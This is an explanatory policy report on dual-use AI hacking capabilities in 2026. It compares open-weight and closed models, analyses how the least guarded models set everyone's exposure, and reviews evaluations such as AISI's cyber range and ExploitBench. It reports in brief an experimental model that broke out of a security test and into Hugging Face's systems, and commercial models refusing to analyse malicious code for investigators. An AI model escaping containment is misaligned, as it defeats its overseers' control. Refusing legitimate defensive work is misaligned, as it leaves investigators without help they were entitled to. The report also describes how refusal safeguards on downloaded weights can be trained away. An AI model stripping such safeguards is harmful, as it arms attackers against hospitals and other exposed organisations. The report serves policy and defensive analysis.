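# Uneven security practices among AI developers and the spread of dual-use cyber capabilities

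## What cyber-capable AI models are and who can restrain their use

A cyber-capable AI model is a general-purpose AI model that can find flaws in software and work out how to break in through them. Software companies and security teams use such models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and criminals and state hackers use them to attack. During 2026 the strongest models became good enough at this work that their developers began to argue in public about who should have them, and the White House began asking for commitments. Some developers let only vetted organisations use their most capable models for security work, while others publish a whole model for anyone to download.

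### Why one skill serves repair and attack

Suppose a front-door lock can be opened by pushing in a strip of plastic at the right angle. The weakness in the lock is a vulnerability. The strip, cut to shape, together with the knowledge of how to push it, is an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to get in. While nobody who could fix the lock knows about the weakness, it is a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to prepare a repair. Software is worse than locks in that every copy of a program has the same flaw, and an attacker can often try it from another country.

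Dual-use cyber capability is an AI model's ability to do security work, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, that serves attackers and defenders alike. Defenders looking for a flaw do nearly everything that attackers do. Both study the software, guess where it might fail and keep trying until they break in. Defenders even need a working exploit, since it is the best proof that the flaw is real, and its failure after a repair is the best proof that the repair works. Their work differs only in the last step, when defenders fix the flaw instead of using it to cause harm.

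A developer probably could not easily build a model that programs well but lacks cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which announced early access to Claude Mythos Preview for selected defenders, attributes the model's strength in security to its general skill at understanding and modifying complex software. Similarly, the Chinese company Z.ai wrote in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training, the later stage in which a developer improves a base model through examples and practice. Developers also add some of this ability on purpose. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

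AI gained this ability in about two years. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, traces the steps. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent in a US military research contest found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used the leading models of the day to find 15 zero-days in open-source programs, and Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20 more. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos Preview had found thousands. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), earlier models could find flaws but seldom exploit them, whereas Mythos Preview did both with no human help after the first instruction.

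Meserole told the subcommittee that none of this was a sudden jump. Part of the evidence was a forecast from early 2025 that scores on a well-known programming test would reach 87% a year later. Leading models scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a different conclusion about the same spring. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 account for some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing in 2023. Both may be right, since programming and hacking tests measure different things. AISI's tests are more relevant for judging exposure to attack.

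Dual use also means that safeguards against misuse (training a model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring, and banning accounts) can obstruct defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The company used a Chinese model instead. An investigator's request and an attacker's request can contain the same code, and a filter has little other information to tell them apart.

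### Model weights and what publishing them gives up

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion of them, according to its download page. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through services it controls, such as a website, an app or an API. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call these models "open source", but Hall points out that the term is loose, because developers don't usually publish the training data or code.

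AISI's account of the difference for safety comes down to who controls access. The main safeguards fare as follows.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model after download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works unless a user finds a way round it | Comes with the weights, but a user can often train it away |
| Request and answer filters | The developer can run them on all use | Work only where whoever runs the model wants them |
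| Monitoring | The developer can look for signs of misuse | None on a private machine |
| Account bans | The developer can cut a user off | No account to ban |
| Withdrawal | The developer can correct the model or take it down | Copies remain in circulation |

Refusal training is the only safeguard on the list that comes with a downloaded model, and it is easy to undo. For example, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai said it had released GLM-5.3 with systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. By AISI's reasoning, Z.ai can guarantee the screening and monitoring only on its own service, so a criminal who runs the model on a private machine has to get past only the training.

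The last row of the table matters most for anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights. A developer who finds a weakness in a closed model's filters can repair them the same week, but can do very little after an open-weight release it regrets. The download page for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in one month, along with 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones, and deleting the page would not recall any of them. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can still choose to filter its customers' requests, but users who dislike the filters can host the model themselves.

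Keeping a model closed limits who can use its abilities only while its weights are secure and rivals cannot learn enough from its outputs. Someone who steals the weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open model's weights. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole told the subcommittee that distillation transfers the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards.

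None of this means that open release is generally a mistake. AISI lists several benefits: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a particular job, pay only for computing, and rely on a model that no provider will change or retire. Some safety research also needs the weights. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, cited Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for the political argument that open models prevent a mass concentration of power. Open models can also help defenders, who in the Hugging Face investigation needed a model that would do as they asked.

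### The developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed. In October 2026, the top eight models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, were all closed, according to *Media Monitor*. Anthropic and OpenAI also require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

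The leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, named the main model families as GLM from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Kimi from Moonshot, DeepSeek from the company of that name, and Qwen from Alibaba. These models trail the best closed models in ability but are widely used. Hall cited a Mozilla report finding that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for programmers choosing among many models, were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter is only one marketplace and its customers are not typical, so the ranking reflects the choices of programmers who compare models more than those of the public.

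The lead among these companies changes quickly. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released in June. CAISI then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, and by September it ranked GLM-5.3 first. Persuading one of these companies to hold back would therefore have less effect than it might seem.

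Three more developers don't fit neatly into either group. Meta became known for its open-weight Llama models and still publishes some weights. Hedlin links to Meta's Muse Glimmer when describing open models small enough for a personal device. Mistral, a French company, has published the weights of many models and sold others only as a service. xAI, which SpaceX now owns, develops Grok. In 2025 it published the weights of Grok 2.5 after a newer version had replaced it. Publishing an older model is less risky than publishing the best one, but how much less depends on what the older model can do.

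### Security culture, liability and risk tolerance

How easily people can misuse a model depends a good deal on whether its developer publishes the weights, but also on the developer's security culture, liability and risk tolerance.

Security culture is the care a developer takes to protect its own systems and to find out and report what its models can do. One visible sign is whether it publishes cyber test results with a new model. Anthropic did so for Mythos Preview. CAISI recorded that Z.ai had reported no results on cyber benchmarks for GLM-5.2, although the company published such scores for GLM-5.3 two months later. Published results are useful but far from decisive evidence, because a company can document its models thoroughly and still be careless with its files. Tauschek's *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* recounts that in March 2026 Anthropic exposed more than 3,000 internal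 items by mistakenly marking them public, which revealed the existence of Mythos. Five days later, more than 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code leaked.

Liability is the harm done with a model that the law can make its developer pay for. The release terms give a first indication of its extent. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use and disclaims liability. Commercial developers also limit their liability, so on paper they differ from Z.ai in degree. But a hospital whose systems are broken into has not agreed to any of these terms, and it may matter more to the hospital whether the developer has money within a court's reach.

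Risk tolerance is how much chance of harm a developer will accept to release a model. It shows here in how long a developer restricts a model it knows to be dangerous. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI made registration a standing requirement. Two weeks is short, but Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

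These differences may leave some models far easier to misuse than others, and the easiest ones may determine how exposed everyone is to misuse, including people who never use them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue something similar in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They say Z.ai released a model with strong hacking ability "without meaningful safeguards" and so added significantly to what malicious actors can do. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their findings need checking against other people's.

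The claim that the least guarded models set everyone's level of risk is harder to establish. It requires those models to be capable enough for attackers to find useful, and in July AISI estimated that open-weight models take four to seven months to match closed ones. It also requires that a capable model be what attackers lack. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the surrounding software that lets a model run code and act by itself. Defenders can also download the same models. Ion Stoica of Berkeley argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. This is an objection to restricting those developers, but it tends to support the claim that the least guarded models set the level of risk.

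### Timeline of 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits its use to selected organisations.
- 16 June: Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, which CAISI later judges to have been probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.
- 14 August: Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights for two weeks of testing with security partners.
- 17 September: CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities.
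- 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe.
- 3 December: The White House publishes deadlines for the six signatories, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out: an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027.

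## Tracing how one developer's weak safeguards expose everyone

The argument that the least guarded models determine everyone's exposure assumes that an attacker can choose among several models and will use whichever helps most. If one developer makes its model refuse more often, the attacker switches to another developer's model, so the extra refusals shift the misuse without preventing it. A numerical example makes the argument clearer and shows where it fails.

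### The attacker's choice of model

What an attacker wants is usable help, meaning the chance that a model does the job once its safeguards have had their effect:

usable help = completion rate if unblocked × (1 − share of attempts blocked)

An attacker who can use any model can choose the one that gives the most help. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Combating Terrorism Center article on terrorists' use of AI, treats capability as the upper limit of the threat and how readily the model complies as the critical variable within that limit.

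The models and figures in this example are invented. Model A is closed and well guarded. It completes a certain attack 80% of the time if unblocked, but blocks 95% of attempts, so 4% succeed. Model B is less capable and completes the attack 50% of the time, but it blocks nothing, so the attacker uses B. A's developer then raises its blocking rate to 99%, which makes no difference to the victims because the attacker wasn't using A.

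Stronger safeguards on A do help against a harder attack, which B completes only 1% of the time while A still completes 80%. When A's safeguards block 95% of attempts, the attacker does best with A and succeeds 4% of the time. Raising the blocking rate to 99% cuts success with A to 0.8%, so the attacker switches to B and succeeds 1% of the time.

| Share of attempts A blocks | Success with A | Attacker's best option if B completes 50% | Attacker's best option if B completes 1% |
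|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 50% | 1% |

A's safeguards help even against the easier attack, since without them the attacker would use A and succeed 80% of the time. But once A blocks 37.5% of attempts, the two models are equally useful to the attacker, and blocking more gives no further protection against this attack. For the harder attack, that point comes at 98.75%. The value of a careful developer's safeguards therefore depends heavily on what the best unguarded model can do, and it falls as that model improves. How fast it falls depends on the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one.

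The example leaves out repeated attempts. If each attempt on A succeeds 4% of the time and the attempts are independent, 17 attempts give an even chance of success, compared with 87 at 0.8%. This is one reason for developers to monitor accounts and ban attackers, which limits how many attempts they get. The two models may also be less separate than in the table. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which would lower A's blocking rate.

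Assuming that B blocks nothing is reasonable when the attacker is determined, even though most open-weight models refuse some requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that worst-case assessments of open-weight models cover the harm a model could do after malicious retraining.

### Weakest links and burglar alarms

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) writes it as X = min(xᵢ), where xᵢ is each community member's contribution to a public good and X is the amount everyone receives. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer security and compares it to a city wall of uneven height, which protects the city only as well as its lowest stretch. In the AI example, xᵢ is the share of attacks that fail with each model. For the easier attack,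 that share is 96% for A and 50% for B, so everyone's protection is 50%. A model that has no safeguards but cannot hack does not lower the minimum, because attacks made with it fail anyway.

Hirshleifer's weakest-link theory offers some hope. When the lowest contribution decides the outcome, anyone who slacks off suffers directly, so people gain little by leaving the work to others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found support for this in the laboratory, where people shirked least in weakest-link games and most in games where only the largest contribution counted.

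This hopeful result probably doesn't carry over to AI developers, because it assumes that everyone who builds the wall also lives behind it. A developer that publishes a dangerous model runs some of the same flawed software as everyone else, but most of the harm will fall on the hospitals and companies that attackers break into. A developer that can't pay damages or that courts can't reach has even less to lose.

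Varian found that in the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the system is. If costs vary, reliability also falls as more parties join, because it becomes more likely that one of them finds care very expensive. Care is very expensive for a developer whose business depends on publishing weights, since a strong guarantee against misuse would mean not publishing them.

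*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) examines how one party's carelessness affects another's incentives. Its main example is an airline deciding whether to screen bags for bombs. Screening catches dangerous bags that the airline checks in itself, but not those that arrive from another airline. Suppose screening costs 95 and a bomb costs 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of accepting a bomb at its own desk, and any airline has a 20% chance of receiving one from a partner that doesn't screen. If the partner screens, screening is worthwhile because it costs 95 and avoids an expected loss of 100. If the partner doesn't, the airline's expected cost is 295 with screening and 280 without. So either both airlines screen or neither does, and both outcomes are stable.

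Computer networks are worse, in their account, because one compromised machine can endanger all the others. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the benefit of protecting your own machine shrinks towards zero.

Only part of this model applies to AI developers. It requires one party's neglect to hurt the other parties making the decision, and OpenAI doesn't lose customers' data because Z.ai published weights. It does apply in that careful developers achieve less for the public when others are careless. A developer that pays for safeguards to reduce the number of attacks therefore has less reason to do so, though one protecting its reputation will continue regardless.

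Kunreuther and Heal also point out that parties with different costs may settle on different choices. With the numbers above, an airline that can screen for less than 80 will do so whatever its partner does, and one whose cost is above 100 never will. This mixed outcome looks more like the present state of AI than the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes careful developers will lead the rest by example, because their example can sway only those whose costs fall in between.

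Kunreuther and Heal offer a contrasting case that is the closest match to the attacker's choice. Suppose a burglar will pick one of ten identical houses at random. If one householder installs an alarm and puts up a sign about it, the risk to that house falls from 10% to zero, the risk to each of the other nine rises to about 11%, and the number of burglaries stays the same. A model's refusals are as easy to notice as the sign, since anyone can type a request and see whether the model refuses. The AI case is worse in one way, because the neighbours can buy their own alarms but a hospital has no say in how model B is guarded.

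Hidden protection, by contrast, can also benefit people who don't have it. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a hidden tracking device for stolen cars. Its buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, because thieves who can't tell which cars have it are deterred from stealing any of them. Unannounced monitoring could have a similar effect among models that people can reach only through a developer's service, but it does not deter someone running downloaded weights.

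### Why a developer might choose weak safeguards

Competition is the obvious explanation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

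Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are drawn from a range whose maximum is μ, so a high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams settles on a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

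The race model assumes that only the winner's safety counts. That is sensible for a race to a single AI that changes everything, but not for misuse, where an attacker can use the AI that came second or fifth. A careless team adds to the danger even if it finishes last, so the race model's percentages are of little use for estimating the risk of hacking. One of its results may still be useful. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to the same maximum. A shrinking lead could then do harm both by giving attackers a better model B and by leaving A's developer less room for caution.

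Selling access to a model also gives a developer a financial reason to loosen its safeguards. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test problems for AI models drawn from game theory, includes an invented scenario in which two firms decide whether to do this. If only one does, most of the high-paying borderline and malicious users go to that firm, and global risk stays high. The scenario illustrates the incentive but is not evidence of how firms behave. The incentive also doesn't apply to developers that give their weights away, because they earn no fees from those users.

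A dangerous release can happen even when every developer means well. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several well-meaning agents, each able to take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value to the common good with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent determines whether the step is taken. If the step is actually harmful by one standard deviation of the error, a single agent will take it about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

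Publishing model weights has the right structure for this, since one developer is enough and nobody can recall the copies. Other parts of the model fit less well:

- It assumes independent errors. Developers read much the same research and test results, so their errors overlap, which makes it less likely that one of them errs alone.
- It assumes that everyone acts for the common good. Commercial motives push towards release even when a developer's estimate is gloomy.
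- It assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it. Publishing a model well ahead of the other open ones changes far more than publishing the fifth of its kind.

The unilateralist's curse therefore explains how a developer acting in good faith could release something harmful, but it gives a poor estimate of how often this would happen. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents become more reluctant to act alone. In one of their examples, each of four agents should act only if it estimates the action's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action in general. The original model leaves room for this disagreement because it describes a problem only when the action is in fact harmful. If publishing an AI model helps defenders more than attackers, it is an advantage that a single developer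 can publish one without the others' agreement.

### Using the time before an ability spreads

So far B's ability has been a fixed number, but it rises over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this to better chips and algorithms, which keep cutting the cost of training a model to a given standard. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a well-known test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs have an access effect, because more developers can afford a given ability, and a performance effect, because the biggest spenders can train more capable models than before. The leaders stay ahead as abilities spread, so they usually encounter each dangerous ability first.

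In the example, there are always some attacks that only A can carry out well, but the list keeps changing. A's safeguards matter for a given attack for a while, then mostly stop mattering.

Pilz and colleagues add two qualifications that matter for hacking. First, a leader's advantage shrinks where better performance stops being useful, as happened with reading handwritten digits. The same may be true of hacking some targets. Against a clinic running badly outdated software, a model that is good enough to get in is about as useful as the best in the world. Second, in their basic model, developers have only the abilities they train for themselves. When a developer publishes its weights, others get its model's abilities without waiting until they can train a similar model.

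Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues from the same trend that rules aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, become more invasive and less effective over time, because they have to cover more people every year as the ability gets cheaper. Rules aimed at whichever models are most advanced can instead concentrate on a few enormous training runs. Toner suggests treating the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use that time to prepare the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into widely used security software, and plan for recovery from large attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues for adaptation, on the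 grounds that controlling which systems people build and how they spread gets harder as developers multiply, and blocks good uses along with bad ones.

A's safeguards can keep an ability scarce while defenders get ready, even though they can't keep it from attackers forever. Toner sees two ways to lengthen this buffer: delaying the date when an ability becomes widely available, and forecasting that date earlier. Earlier forecasts seem easier to agree on because they don't require anyone to withhold a model.

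The weak point is the length of the buffer. Toner had in mind a delay of months or years before open equivalents appear, and AISI's estimate of four to seven months is at the short end of that range. In half a year, a browser maker that sends out updates automatically can do a lot, but a hospital that has to replace equipment can do very little. Toner concedes that the buffer may prove too short, and that some new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer.

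### Objections

Attackers may not be limited by skill. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, points out that automated bug-finding tools have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Attackers also have to choose a target, avoid detection and turn access into money, and a model may not help much with these tasks.

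The objection has some force, but it mostly affects the size of the harm, not which model determines it. If an attacker completes all the other steps only one time in ten, the best option's chance of success in the easier case falls from 50% to 5%, but B is still the better choice. The comparison with older tools is also less reassuring for writing exploits than for finding flaws, because a tool that crashes a program shows where a weakness might be, but someone still has to work out how to get in through it. Finding out how often attackers have actually preferred less guarded models requires evidence from past attacks.

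The argument also assumes that attackers can switch models freely, which many can't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the largest models take expertise to run and adapt, which concentrates their risk among well-resourced actors. If half of all attackers can't use B, everyone still succeeds at the easier attack 80% of the time when A is unguarded. When A blocks 99%, the average success rate falls to about 25%, compared with 50% if everyone could switch. Even small obstacles may put off attackers with little at stake, since attackers give up in Varian's analysis with an adversary if their costs are high enough relative to their gains.

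This is probably the best reason to think a careful developer's safeguards do more than the simple argument implies. But it applies mainly to unskilled attackers, and switching may get easier for them too. One skilled person can strip a model's safeguards and share the result, and according to the same framework, a single such modification can reach many users.

Finally, a model that anyone can download is available to defenders as well. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that older bug-finding tools, also available to both sides, became core defensive tools partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. They think restricting models gains a few months at most, and would rather governments put the effort into resilience. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) agree in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that restricted access limits defensive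 uses along with harmful ones, but they expect attackers often to have the easier task, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything.

In the example, defenders who use B to find and fix the flaws that B can exploit will lower its 50%, but only if the fixes reach the systems that need them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places at real risk. A widely shared model may well make a school that hasn't installed last year's updates less safe, even while it protects a software company with a good security team.

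## Measuring how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability

In the earlier example, the value of model A's safeguards depended on how well the unguarded model B could do the same job. Evaluators usually express the gap between two such models as a capability lag. They run a new open-weight model and several older closed models on the same tasks, find the closed model that did about as well, and subtract its release date from the open-weight model's. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so if it performs like a closed model released that February, it is four months behind.

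Months are a convenient unit for measuring the lag because defenders plan in them. Most estimates for the leading open-weight models of 2026 fall between four and seven months, but they depend heavily on the choice of tasks and on how hard the evaluators tried to get each model to perform well. One reasonable way of counting gives no lag for GLM-5.3, which was the most capable of these models at hacking when CAISI assessed it in September.

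### AISI's short tasks and long attack

AISI based its July estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each covering a particular skill, such as attacking a website or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorted the tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
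|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the most cyber-capable closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. The match at expert level is the least certain of these results because it rests on only eight tasks.

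The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. That put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking when it was released. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore longer than seven months, and AISI's headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes V4-Pro.

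AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of its plan during a long task. The second problem may be easier for an attacker to fix, for example with better software that helps the model follow its plan.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual bills could differ.

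The comparison gave every model the same number of tokens, not the same amount of money. An attacker with $850 could run Opus 4.6 on the range ten times or GLM-5.2 eighteen times. The lag would probably be somewhat shorter at equal cost, though extra runs don't help much if the model always stalls at the same step.

AISI said its set-up probably understated the open-weight models' ability slightly, because it did no tuning to improve their performance. It also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month.

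### ExploitBench and the 400-point scale

Much of the evidence on GLM-5.3 comes from ExploitBench, a public test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

Sixteen flags mark the model's progress. The early ones are for reaching the faulty code and making V8 crash. Later ones are for reading and writing the computer's memory at will, and the last is for arbitrary code execution, making the program run any code the attacker chooses. Because the model starts with the patch, ExploitBench measures how well it builds exploits but reveals little about how well it finds flaws. The closest real situation is an attacker who studies a published fix and then attacks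 people who haven't installed it.

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of all available flags, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, all with standard errors of about one percentage point. CAISI's other main hacking test, CTF-Archive Diamond, consists of difficult puzzles from an online training platform. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of them, but GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on this test, 70.5% to 65.6%.

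To combine results like these, CAISI borrows a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is at the same time, so that together they best explain who solved what. With both measured in points, the model is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task about 91% of the time.

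The ExploitBench scores give a rough idea of how large a real difference is on this scale. If each flag counts as a task, GLM-5.2's odds of capturing one are 21.4 to 78.6, or 0.27, and Mythos Preview's are 1.34, which is 4.9 times as high. That makes the difference 400 × log₁₀(4.9), or about 276 points. The same calculation for the puzzles gives only about 188 points. Both figures are approximate because averaging over easy and hard tasks tends to shrink the difference. A single ability score also can't capture a case where GPT-5.5 beats Mythos Preview at puzzles but loses to it at browser exploits.

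CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. This is a four-month lag, the same as on AISI's narrow tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the same comparison, up from 21.4% two weeks earlier. That change is about a third of the gap between the two Chinese models, which is a good reason not to read much into small differences.

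The flags Kimi K3 missed were the most serious ones. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most cyber-capable models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The average can understate the risk, because an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to succeed.

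### GLM-5.3's jump in exploit building

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after it published GLM-5.2. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own results, which it used to compare the model with Mythos 5, a later restricted model from Anthropic. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. By Z.ai's account, its model had caught up in finding flaws but was well behind in turning them into attacks.

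Developers have an interest in high scores, but others have since run ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, published its results on 30 October. According to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the model averaged 8.34 flags out of 16, or 52.1%, in the institute's tests, compared with Z.ai's figure of about 8.7. CAISI reported a score of about 9.8, or 61%, but it took the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one.

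| ExploitBench score | CAISI | Japanese institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 21.0% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 32% (with AISI) | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 32.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61% (best of three) | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | – | – |
| Mythos 5 | – | – | 78.0% |

The evaluators' results agree closely enough to establish that the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 was real. They suggest that GLM-5.3 is near Mythos Preview and well short of Mythos 5. The CAISI column is not evidence that GLM-5.3 has overtaken Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3's score there is the best of three tries, which is higher than the same model would score on a single try.

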